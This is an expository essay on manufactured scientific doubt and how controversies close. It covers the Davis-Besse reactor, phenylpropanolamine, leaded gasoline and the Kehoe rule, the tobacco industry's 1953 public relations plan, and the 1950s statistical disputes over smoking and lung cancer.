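# Manufactured uncertainty and the closure of scientific controversies: how industry-funded doubt has shaped regulation

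## What manufactured uncertainty and controversy closure mean

Manufactured uncertainty, also called manufactured doubt, is doubt about a scientific finding that an interested party produces or magnifies to avoid or delay regulation or liability. In *Manufactured Uncertainty* (2006), the public health researcher David Michaels traced the practice among makers of cigarettes, asbestos, benzene, beryllium, lead, plastics and other products. The practice works because evidence about what makes people ill is almost never complete. Someone has to decide when a question is settled enough to act on, and scientists, courts, regulators and philosophers have used different standards.

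### A reactor in Ohio

Michaels begins with the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo. Operators of other plants had found cracks in the tubes that guide control rods through the reactor's steel lid. In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, asked operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. Inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its refueling stop at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, then dropped it and agreed with the company on a shutdown date of February 16. During the repairs that followed, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through six inches of steel beside one tube, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the coolant.

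Michaels writes that an NRC manager demanded "absolute proof" of damage before he would order a shutdown, and that only a shutdown could supply it. His source, *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* by the NRC's Inspector General (2002), describes many staff members, rather than a single manager, as unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation, although the regulations let the agency act whenever it lacked "reasonable assurance" of safety. The indirect evidence was strong. All six sister plants had found cracks, and FirstEnergy's own analysis estimated that between one and nine tubes were leaking.

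The NRC's commissioners unanimously rejected the finding about absolute proof. Their chairman replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that a shutdown order required no such proof, that the staff had judged the extra weeks safe, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. Nobody had been looking for corrosion. Congress's auditors concluded in *Nuclear Regulation* (GAO, 2004) that the agency's risk estimate was flawed and too low. They also found so little documentation that they could not judge whether the decision had been reasonable.

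So the hole in the lid does not show that the staff misjudged the cracks. The case is useful more narrowly, as an example of how the burden of proof can decide what a regulator does. The August request had left it to operators to show that their plants were sound. If the Inspector General was right, by November some staff thought the agency had to show that the plant was cracked. The same evidence justified a shutdown under the first standard and continued operation under the second. Nobody in the dispute, including the agency accused of requiring absolute proof, defended that as a proper standard.

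### Ordinary doubt and the manufactured kind

Research on disease is uncertain even without industry involvement. Scientists cannot deliberately give people a suspected poison, so they study people already exposed to it at work or at home, or they dose animals and extrapolate. In a passage Michaels quotes, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill told the Royal Society of Medicine in 1965 that "all scientific work is incomplete," but that this does not free anyone to ignore what is already known. A researcher who reports ordinary uncertainty tries to say how large it is and which study would reduce it. Someone manufacturing uncertainty wants it to last, whatever its size. A tobacco executive wrote "Doubt is our product" in 1969.

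Manufactured doubt and honest scientific dispute can look alike from the outside. In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the maker of the weedkiller atrazine, and a group of scientists around the Marshall Institute, a think tank that played down climate change. They listed 28 tactics, five of which appeared in every case: attacking study designs, recruiting reputable allies, misrepresenting data, using absolutist language and influencing government. But peer reviewers also routinely criticize study designs. Goldberg and Vandenberg count such criticism as a tactic when the flaw hardly affects the result, but the dispute is often about whether it does. They also chose cases that others had already documented as campaigns of doubt, with no comparison group of honest disputes, so their list cannot show how often sincere critics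 behave the same way. They acknowledge that they could not always determine intent.

Internal documents can help show intent. In 1968 the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton sent the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, editorial rules for a periodical called *Tobacco and Health Research*. The most important type of story, according to the memo, was one that "casts doubt on the cause and effect theory of disease and smoking." An editor who follows that rule picks stories for their effect on readers, whether or not the stories are true. Such evidence matters in court, where liability may depend on what a company knew. It also gives everyone else a reason to expect a skewed sample of the research, but someone still has to check a study to determine whether a particular criticism of it is wrong.

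Lawsuits have made hundreds of millions of pages of company records public, but Akselrad and Proctor (2026), in *INDRA*, warn against taking them at face value. Some of the records were written with a future lawsuit in mind, a habit Akselrad and Proctor call "eavescasting." A reassuring memo is therefore weak evidence of good faith, while a damaging one is stronger evidence because its writer had good reason not to write it. The lack of any memo proves little. Michaels himself doubts that most hired scientists knowingly defend deadly products. He thinks they persuade themselves that the products are safe. If he is right, the place to look for intent is among the people who commissioned the work and chose what to publicize.

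### Ending a dispute and settling it

Controversy closure is the ending of a scientific dispute, by whatever process. Beauchamp (1987), in *Scientific Controversies*, insisted that closure is an outcome, separate from the processes that lead to it. Resolution is closure reached because evidence and argument settled the question. A dispute can also end through a vote, a ruling, a bargain or a loss of funding, and scholars have sorted these routes into typologies.

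The argument over Davis-Besse's deadline closed with a compromise. FirstEnergy offered some precautions and a date six weeks earlier than the one it wanted, and the NRC withdrew its threat before anyone had inspected the tubes. Whether that decision was sound was still unresolved when the plant restarted in March 2004.

A controversy can also continue in public after scientists have resolved it. In 1989 a Tobacco Institute spokeswoman said on national television that the evidence on lung cancer was "just statistics" and that nobody had yet established a causal relationship, although the US Surgeon General had announced one 25 years earlier. Anyone who judges the state of a science by whether people still argue about it in public will get such cases wrong, because a company can pay a spokeswoman to keep arguing for years.

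### The statistics in one table

A few statistical terms come up repeatedly in disputes about hazards. In an invented example, researchers follow 2,400 workers, half of whom handle a solvent, and count how many develop a disease.

| Group | People | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, smokers | 800 | 32 | 4% |
| Exposed, nonsmokers | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| **Exposed, all** | **1,200** | **36** | **3%** |
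| Unexposed, smokers | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Unexposed, nonsmokers | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| **Unexposed, all** | **1,200** | **24** | **2%** |

The relative risk is the rate of disease in exposed people divided by the rate in unexposed people. Here it is 3 percent over 2 percent, or 1.5. A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference.

Chance might account for the gap. A confidence interval is a range of values compatible with the data, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95 percent. For these workers, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.90 to 2.50. A result is statistically significant when it would occur less often than a chosen threshold, usually 5 percent of the time, if there were no effect. With no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this wide would still appear in about 12 of every 100 such studies, so the result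 is not significant. The interval is consistent with this because it includes 1, which means no difference, but it also includes 2, which means a doubling of the disease. "No significant increase" is therefore a much weaker claim than "no increase," though a publicist can easily substitute the second for the first.

With ten times as many workers and the same rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.28 to 1.76, and the result would be statistically significant even though the solvent has no effect in this example. Smokers in the table fall ill at a rate of 4 percent whether or not they handle the solvent, and nonsmokers at 1 percent. The exposed group has more illness because it contains more smokers. Smoking is a confounder here, a factor linked to both exposure and disease that can produce or hide an association between them. A bigger study reduces the role of chance but does not remove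 confounding.

This makes confounding a serious objection but also a very convenient one, because a critic can suggest that some unmeasured factor might be responsible for the result of any observational study. A serious critic names the factor and works out whether it is strong enough to explain the result. In the table, smoking has to quadruple the risk of the disease and be twice as common among the solvent workers to produce a relative risk of only 1.5.

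### How much evidence is enough

A false positive is a conclusion that an effect exists when it does not, and a false negative is a failure to detect an effect that does exist. A stricter significance threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives, and no threshold reduces both in a given study. Using more subjects would reduce both, but it would cost more. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, cites about $3 million for a two-year cancer study of 200 rats. With 50 rats at each dose, that study would still miss a chemical that gave cancer to one extra animal in a hundred, a rate that would mean 10,000 extra cases in a city of a million people.

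False negatives also let a publicist mislead people using only genuine studies. Suppose a chemical causes disease and each study has a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect. About four of twenty competent studies will miss it, and a publicist can circulate only those four without falsifying anything. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model of this practice, which they call selective sharing. They concluded that small manipulations of the sample of results people see can have a disproportionate effect on what they believe, even when the scientific record itself is intact. The model shows what the tactic can do in principle, but how much it affected real smokers is harder to establish. The usual defense is to judge a question by the weight of evidence, which means considering all relevant studies, each weighted by its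 quality and relevance.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that statistics alone cannot determine where to set the threshold for accepting a hypothesis. He reasoned that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though no evidence ever verifies one completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need more confidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner quoted a textbook remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary significance levels, such as 5 percent.

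Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, after Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. A simple version fits on one line. Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real, *U* the cost of leaving a real hazard unregulated, and *O* the cost of regulating something harmless. Regulation has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *O* / (*O* + *U*).

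The threshold is 10 percent if a missed hazard costs nine times as much as a needless rule, and 90 percent if the costs are reversed. Demanding absolute proof raises it to 100 percent. For any finite cost of regulation, that makes sense only if *U* is zero, meaning the harm is given no weight.

The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, among others, objected that weighing consequences is not the scientist's job. On this view, scientists report how probable a hypothesis is, and whoever uses the science decides whether that is probable enough. Rudner had anticipated this objection, arguing that to report a probability of *p* is already to accept the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. His argument is a little hasty. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that the critics were right about Rudner's version, then revises it to apply to scientists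 who advise policymakers.

Douglas has a better reply, which is that scientists make many of the choices long before they have a probability to report. Her example is a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical, who fed dioxin to rats and looked for liver tumors. Pathologists have read the same slides of female rat livers at least three times, for the original study, for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and got three different sets of counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they voted, and four votes counted as consensus. The vote closed the dispute but hardly resolved it. Maine relaxed its dioxin rule after the new count. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless risks underregulation, and one who calls every borderline growth cancer risks overregulation. Concealing the doses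 from the pathologists would not have fixed this, because most of the borderline cases were in livers from the higher-dose rats, which were visibly damaged. The regulator receives the final count without seeing these choices, and so cannot reweigh them.

The argument still has opponents, including Brian MacGillivray, who defends value-free risk assessment. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) concede that his criticisms defeat some formulations of the argument, but maintain that inquiry involves trade-offs no formal method can settle. Douglas herself limits the claim, holding that the consequences of an error hardly matter when its chance is tiny, and that wanting something to be true is never evidence for it.

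Manufacturers as well as regulators can appeal to inductive risk. A manufacturer may sincerely believe that needless rules do more damage than missed hazards, and may ask for strong evidence for that reason. Others can openly dispute that judgment about which error is worse. But when the manufacturer presents its demand for more proof as purely scientific, an argument about science replaces the argument about policy, as Michaels complains.

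### Who pays for delay

Delay works against whoever has to prove the case. If a product stays on sale until a regulator demonstrates harm, every month of dispute is another month of sales, and the public carries the risk in the meantime. The company can benefit without winning the dispute, as long as prolonging it costs less than the sales are worth. But the maker of a new drug must show that it is safe before selling it, so that company wants a clear answer quickly.

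Phenylpropanolamine (PPA) was a decongestant and appetite suppressant sold in the United States without a prescription. Since the early 1970s, doctors had been reporting strokes in young women who took it. Two decades later the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) questioned its safety, and the manufacturers eventually agreed to pay for a study and chose Yale's medical school to run it. In October 1999 they learned that the Yale team had linked PPA to stroke. They turned to the Weinberg Group, a product defense firm, which is a consultancy that companies hire to contest evidence that their products cause harm. Its epidemiologists carried out a reanalysis, which is a new analysis of another team's underlying data, the individual records behind the published results. By the time the FDA asked companies to stop selling PPA in November 2000, the manufacturers had reformulated products ready to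 ship.

Michaels estimates that the manufacturers stalled for almost a year. The FDA would have needed part of that time to review the study anyway, so stalling did not cause all of the delay. Still, the delay benefited the manufacturers while putting users at risk. PPA brought in more than $500 million a year, or over $40 million a month, and according to an FDA analysis it caused 200 to 500 strokes a year among people aged 18 to 49. If the FDA had been able to halt sales during the dispute, the manufacturers would have lost that monthly revenue and had little reason to pursue a long reanalysis.

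## Leaded gasoline and cigarettes, 1921 to 1954

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors' laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stopped gasoline engines from knocking. Knock, the rattle of fuel burning too fast, kept carmakers from building more efficient engines with higher compression. Leaded gasoline went on sale on February 1, 1923. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey soon set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive, and the chemical company DuPont manufactured it.

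Nobody had tested what the exhaust would do to people. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces the early warnings through government files. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on the industry's data. When Surgeon General Hugh Cumming wrote to DuPont that December, Midgley answered that "no actual experimental data has been taken," and that the average street would probably contain too little lead to detect.

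General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. The bureau promised to keep progress reports from the press, and its staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case they leaked. By August 1924 Ethyl had a contract requiring the bureau to get the company's approval before publishing its papers.

Between October 26 and 30, 1924, five of the 49 workers at Standard Oil's tetraethyl lead plant in Elizabeth, New Jersey, died, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe lead poisoning. Men had also died at the Dayton laboratory and at DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey. Midgley blamed careless workers. He washed his hands in the compound to reassure reporters, although the year before he had taken a long holiday in Florida to recover from lead poisoning. The day after the fifth death in Elizabeth, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary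 findings that exhaust from leaded gasoline posed no danger to the public. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the fuel anyway.

### The conference of May 1925

Cumming invited manufacturers, union representatives and scientists to a one-day conference in Washington on May 20, 1925. Ethyl had already stopped selling by then, according to the transcript, the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). One delegate pointed out that the conference could hardly recommend discontinuing something "already discontinued." Ethyl also wanted to keep the decision its own, so its representatives objected to any resolution ordering a halt, and the delegates settled for endorsing the voluntary suspension "as wise." Rosner and Markowitz instead write that Ethyl announced at the end of the day that it was suspending sales, and they count this as a victory for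 the critics.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, gave the conference an estimate of the danger. He and a colleague had measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets at about one part in 10,000. Burning leaded gasoline releases predictable amounts of carbon monoxide and lead, so he could estimate the lead in the air from the carbon monoxide. He calculated that someone breathing the air of a busy street for ten hours would inhale about half a milligram of lead. A milligram a day, according to an authority he cited, would almost certainly cause poisoning, and garage workers would absorb much more than people in the street. His figure was an upper estimate because it assumed that no lead stuck in the muffler.

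On the other side, a Navy officer described leaning into leaded exhaust during a ten-hour flight without feeling ill. This was some evidence that the exhaust did not poison people quickly, but it did not address slow poisoning. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said city health statistics did not justify a ban. Most of the public health experts there agreed with him that the case against the fuel was unproven.

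### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired the year before, told the conference that Ethyl would stop distributing leaded gasoline at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard," but that nobody should throw away so useful a material "on the basis of opinions." Historians call this position the Kehoe rule, under which lead stays in use until someone shows that it does harm. M. DeM. Touart, a New York hospital director, proposed instead that the fuel stay off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous.

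Nriagu (1998), following the historian Alan Loeb, explains in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that the rule favored Ethyl whatever the science showed. If lead in exhaust was harmless, the company had been right to sell the additive. If it was harmful, the proof would take years, and the delay would harm the public rather than the company. No one could enforce the promise to stop, either. Cumming opened the conference by saying that no federal law let his agency restrict the compound, even if it proved harmful.

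Kehoe's appeal to usefulness had some force, because banning a product does more harm when it has no substitute. But the industry's case on this point was weaker than it sounded. Ethyl's president, Charles Kettering, told the same conference that alcohols and some other fuels allowed high compression without knock, though he said ordinary gasoline did not. The European Environment Agency has since described an alcohol additive as equally effective, and *Ethyl lead gas history* rejects as false the industry's claim that it had no alternative.

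Francis Patterson, a Pennsylvania industrial hygiene official, asked where clinical data would come from if nobody made or sold the fuel. He thought only continued use could supply the proof, whereas at Davis-Besse only a shutdown could have done so. Haven Emerson, a public health professor at Columbia, answered that investigators could supply the fuel to test garages without reopening retail sales. The delegates asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, pay for their work entirely from public funds, and have a report by January.

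The committee examined 252 men in Ohio, and the comparison was a sensible one as far as it went.

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded gasoline | 36 |
| Garage and filling station workers, leaded | 57 |
| Garage and filling station workers, unleaded | 21 |
| Workers in two plants with heavy lead dust | 61 |

The drivers in the leaded group had used the fuel for only about two years, so harm that took ten years to appear, or that mainly affected children, would not have shown up in these men. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided it was properly regulated. The members warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease from even slight storage of lead in the body, and they urged Congress to pay for further study. Sales resumed that June. Kehoe carried out the follow-up studies,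 which the industry funded.

### When one side pays for the data

The lead industry built and equipped Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. He told a Senate subcommittee in 1966 that the makers and distributors of lead additives had sponsored most of the research on lead in the general population. The European Environment Agency found that almost no one independently studied leaded gasoline for several decades. Kehoe's rule required critics to prove harm, but the industry they were criticizing paid for most of the research that might have provided that proof.

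Funding also affected what counted as a normal level of lead. In 1925 Kehoe argued that people who had worked with tetraethyl lead excreted no more lead than his unexposed controls. Frederick Flinn of Columbia, who was himself working for Ethyl, objected that lead was not a common finding in normal people. Kehoe later argued that lead was a natural part of the human body, that the body got rid of about as much as it took in, and that lead below a certain level in the blood did not poison anyone. If the controls have absorbed lead too, comparing them with exposed workers can hide an effect that both groups share.

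The geochemist Clair Patterson (no relation to the official in 1925) challenged this baseline in 1965. He estimated how much lead Americans would have carried before industry, rather than comparing them with one another. He concluded that typical Americans had at least 100 times that amount in their bodies. The levels considered "normal" were therefore common only because nearly everyone was contaminated. He put lead in preindustrial air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic meter, against more than 1 microgram in cities, an increase of at least 2,000 times. A 2025 review, *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, puts the peak at 100 to 2,600 times natural levels, a range that includes his figure.

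Much of the doubt in 1925 was honest. Leaded gasoline had been on sale for little more than two years, and even Henderson was working from estimates. Manufactured doubt is easier to find at the margins of the debate, as in the conduct of Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official. While consulting for Ethyl, Hayhurst advised the Workers' Health Bureau, a labor group opposed to the fuel, and secretly passed its criticisms to the federal government. He also wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* reporting evidence of "complete safety." After 1926 the larger problem was that the committee's question went back to the industry, which had little reason to answer it quickly.

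### The Plaza Hotel plan

The cigarette companies were in a weaker position in 1953, because scientists they did not fund had produced the evidence against them. Studies of patients had linked smoking to lung cancer, researchers had produced tumors in mice with tobacco tar, and *Reader's Digest* had brought the news to a mass audience. In mid-December, Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, organized a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York for the heads of the major American companies, all but one of whom attended. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to December 15, while Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to December 14. The companies turned to the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton.

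John Hill, who ran the firm, advised against flat denial because the public would attribute it to self-interest. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, the plan was for the companies to demand more science and to create and publicize a major scientific controversy, so that the health effects of smoking would seem unsettled. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024) reports that Hill also persuaded the executives to fund research themselves and to amplify the scientists who already doubted the link. In a memo of December 24, Hill and Knowlton described the companies' difficulty as a "serious problem of public relations."

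On January 4, 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people. It contained three messages that the industry would repeat for decades:

- **No proof of cause.** Research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, the authorities did not agree on one, and there was no proof that smoking was among them.
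- **Statistics are not proof.** The figures linking smoking to cancer could apply "with equal force" to many other aspects of modern life, and numerous scientists questioned whether the figures were valid at all.
- **More research is needed.** The companies pledged to support research "into all phases of tobacco use and health" and announced a new body to do it, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

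The companies did not say what would count as proof, so no study could oblige them to concede. Their point about statistics was a vague confounding objection that named no specific factor. Their call for research is the hardest part to fault, because almost any scientist in 1954 would have agreed with it. But the same advertisement stated the companies' belief that their products were not injurious, which was hard to justify if the science was as open as they claimed.

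Some independent scientists doubted the link between smoking and lung cancer in January 1954, and the tobacco companies later argued in court that their pledges had not been false when they made them. That defense is more plausible for 1954 than for the years after, when the evidence grew much stronger but the industry's three messages hardly changed.

### What the research committee paid for

Hill and Knowlton ran the committee for the companies. Its scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, an accomplished geneticist who doubted that smoking caused cancer. His associate director, Robert Hockett, came from the research foundation that sugar companies had set up in 1943 to fund work that supported their position. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* suggests that Hockett was in a position to teach the tobacco industry how to manipulate science. His move shows that he had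 the opportunity, but not what he passed on. Similarly, the resemblance between Kehoe's rule and the Frank Statement doesn't show that cigarette makers had studied Ethyl.

Much of the committee's money went to immunology, genetics, cell biology, pharmacology and virology. These were respectable fields, and a grant to a good laboratory could produce sound work on how cancers arise. But the committee largely avoided research that tested directly whether smoking made people ill, so the companies could advertise their spending on science with little risk of an unwelcome result. When research did link smoking to cancer, the committee and its successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, seldom told the public, and neither ever acknowledged a proven link with serious disease. The companies dissolved the council under their 1998 settlement with the states, and a federal court later barred them from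 recreating it, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* (2023) recounts.

### From the 1969 memo to the 2006 ruling

The "doubt is our product" memo of 1969 came from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. Its author called doubt the "best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" in the public's mind, and a way to establish a controversy. Both ideas were in Hill's plan of 1953, but the memo was more frank about the opponent. Its author planned to compete with what the public took to be fact, and did not propose to find out whether it was true. In 1972 a Tobacco Institute executive summarized the industry's strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it."

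The US government sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under the federal racketeering law. On August 17, 2006, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that they had committed fraud for half a century, in a scheme that began with the meetings of December 1953. Judge Gladys Kessler called the evidence "overwhelming" in a 1,742-page opinion, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. She wrote that the companies had "suppressed research" and "destroyed documents," the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She held Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and British American Tobacco's investment company liable, and cleared Liggett, the smallest. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

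Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections and to stop using labels such as "light" and "low tar." The government did not get the $10 billion it had also sought for programs to help smokers quit. For reading the ruling as history, it matters that fraud law required the government to prove a scheme to deceive, but not that smokers believed the companies or how many would otherwise have quit.

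### What the documents can prove

*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) notes that the first research based on internal tobacco documents appeared in 1995. The 1998 settlement forced the companies to release far more documents, which the University of California, San Francisco, keeps in a searchable public archive, Truth Tobacco Industry Documents. De Camargo (2026), in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, argues that internal documents have established intent unequivocally in some cases. Tobacco is surely one of them, since planning papers from 1953, 1969 and 1972 describe the same purpose and the companies' public conduct matches it.

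The record is still incomplete and slanted. In 2004 the court sanctioned Philip Morris for destroying evidence and faulted eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level," according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Most of what survives became public because opponents of the industry sought it. Some of its leading interpreters have also taken sides in court. The Harvard historian Allan Brandt testified as a paid expert for the government, according to the Justice Department's *Written Direct Examination of Allan M. Brandt*. That is a reason to check his quotations against the archive, which is now open to anyone. The record on lead is thinner. Rosner and Markowitz relied heavily on federal files, which show what the companies asked of officials but much less of what executives said to one another.

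None of these papers can measure how much regulation the campaigns delayed. Americans bought 369 billion cigarettes in 1954 and 488 billion in 1961. A successful campaign would produce such a rise, but nicotine addiction and the companies' advertising of filters as a safer choice could also explain it, and there is no way to observe what sales would have been without the Frank Statement. An executive's boast that the strategy worked is also weak evidence, because executives and public relations firms had reason to exaggerate the success of their work.

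*A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* says the oil and lead industries thwarted government limits on lead for fifty years, which is the usual figure. This probably overstates the role of doubt. Before 1970 no federal agency had clear power to ban a fuel additive on health grounds, though Congress might have been readier to grant that power if the industry had been less confident. Health evidence, including Herbert Needleman's research on children, also did not end the use of lead by itself. Type Investigations (2000) attributes the phaseout to catalytic converters, which carmakers fitted to cut other pollutants from exhaust and which leaded fuel ruins.

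## The statistical dispute over smoking, 1950 to 1965

Some of the best statistics that the Frank Statement dismissed in 1954 came from Britain. Recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the increase to better diagnosis, while others suspected car exhaust, tarred roads or tobacco. The physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill tested these suspicions and published their first results in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950).

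### Patients in twenty hospitals

Doll and Hill used a case-control design, which starts with people who already have a disease and looks back at what they were exposed to. From April 1948 to October 1949, twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients, and four hospital social workers asked the patients about their smoking histories. For each lung cancer patient, the social workers also questioned someone of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital, who had a disease other than cancer. Anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year or more counted as a smoker.

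| | Lung cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 649 | 649 |
| Men who had never smoked | 2 (0.3%) | 27 (4.2%) |
| Male smokers using 25 or more cigarettes a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |
| Women | 60 | 60 |
| Women who had never smoked | 19 (31.7%) | 32 (53.3%) |

A case-control study cannot give the rate of a disease, because the researchers decide how many people with and without the disease to include. But when a disease is rare, the odds ratio comes close to the relative risk. The odds of having smoked were 647 to 2 among the men with lung cancer and 622 to 27 among the men without it, which gives an odds ratio of about 14. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from roughly 3 to 59, because only two of the men with cancer were nonsmokers. Chance was still a poor explanation, since a difference this large would turn up less than once in a million studies if smoking and lung cancer were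 unrelated.

Interviewer bias was a greater worry, because the interviewers nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer and might have pressed them harder about cigarettes. Doll and Hill could check for this because the interviewers had also questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If the questioning had inflated the patients' answers, these people should have looked like heavy smokers too, but they reported smoking about as much as others without the disease.

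Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing lung cancer. They ruled out the cancer making people smoke, since the habit came first. They also said they could not think of any common cause that would lead people both to smoke and to develop the disease decades later. This was the weakest step in their argument, because such a cause could exist even if they had not thought of it.

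Among smokers, 61.6 percent of the lung cancer patients said they inhaled, compared with 67.2 percent of the others. This result was awkward because, if smoke caused the cancer, inhaling should have increased the risk.

### Following people forward

Critics of case-control studies objected that sick people might misremember their habits or that researchers might choose the wrong people for comparison. A cohort study avoids the first problem by recording habits before the disease appears. In October 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to every doctor on the British medical register. According to *Mortality in relation to smoking*, the 20-year report on the study, 34,440 men sent usable replies, about 69 percent of those alive at the time.

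US Surgeon General Leroy Burney reported the early results of a study of doctors in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959). After four and a half years, 84 of the male doctors aged 35 and over had died of lung cancer. The annual death rate from the disease per 100,000 was 7 for nonsmokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. Doctors who had quit smoking had a lower risk than those who continued.

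In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 for 44 months. Lung cancer killed 127.2 per 100,000 a year among men who had smoked only cigarettes and 12.8 among men who had never smoked, a ratio of about 10 to 1. Harold Dorn of the National Cancer Institute found about the same ratio among 249,000 holders of government life insurance policies. Hammond and Horn also reported a ratio of 64 to 1 between heavy smokers and nonsmokers in their best-documented cases, but this figure was less reliable because it included only four lung cancer deaths among nonsmokers.

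### Berkson on selection

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, had shown in 1946 that two conditions can look related among hospital patients even when they are unrelated in the population, because both affect who gets admitted. This bias could have made Doll and Hill's lung cancer patients look like heavy smokers by contrast if their comparison patients had illnesses that were more common among people who smoked little. Doll and Hill had checked for this by comparing how much patients with heart, stomach, respiratory and other diseases smoked, and had found no clear difference.

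Berkson thought selection could distort cohort studies too, because the men who enrolled were not a random sample. The size of the effect makes this hard to believe. If smoking were harmless and smokers and nonsmokers enrolled at about the same overall rate, a tenfold difference in lung cancer deaths would require that, among men who would later die of the disease, smokers were ten times as likely to enroll as nonsmokers. Some men may have felt ill when they filled in the form, but any distortion from this should fade as the years pass.

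He also pointed out that smokers in both cohorts died more often from a wide variety of diseases, many of which nobody thought had the same cause as cancer. An exposure that seems to raise the death rate from almost everything may only mark out people who differ in some general way. Perhaps nonsmokers were "biologically self-protective," or smokers aged faster. Hammond (1958) reported numbers that could support this argument, with coronary disease making up 52.1 percent of the smokers' excess deaths and lung cancer only 13.5 percent.

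Those percentages count extra deaths, and coronary disease was so common that a modest increase in risk produced many of them. The relative increase was far larger for lung cancer. In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), Hill put the increase in smokers' death rate from other causes at perhaps 10, 20 or even 50 percent, compared with 900 to 1,000 percent for lung cancer. Berkson's suspicion was reasonable as a warning about small increases, but researchers now count smoking as a cause of heart disease as well, so smoking did cause some of the deaths he took for a sign of error.

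### Fisher's gene

Ronald Fisher was a more formidable opponent. He had created much of modern statistics, including the theory of randomized experiments, and was also a leading geneticist. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), a letter to *Nature*, he suggested that a person's genes might influence both the taste for cigarettes and the tendency to develop cancer. Smokers would then get more lung cancer even if smoking did not cause it. Nobody could settle the matter by experiment, because that would have meant assigning young people at random to smoke for decades.

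Fisher offered evidence for half of the idea. In records he had obtained of the smoking habits of male twins in Germany, 24 percent of 51 identical pairs differed distinctly in their habits, compared with 51 percent of 31 fraternal pairs. Identical twins share all their genes, so Fisher concluded that genes had a considerable influence on smoking. Identical twins may also copy each other more, but his conclusion was plausible. He had no data for the other half, a link between those genes and cancer, and wrote only that groups with different genes "would be expected to differ in cancer incidence."

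Fisher also pressed the odd finding that inhaling was less common among patients with lung cancer than among those without it. In *Cancer and Smoking* (1958), he suggested that inhaling might help prevent the disease. In *Inhaling* (1959), he argued that inhaling offered an obvious test of the theory that smoking caused lung cancer, and that Doll and Hill's study had not provided the expected confirmation.
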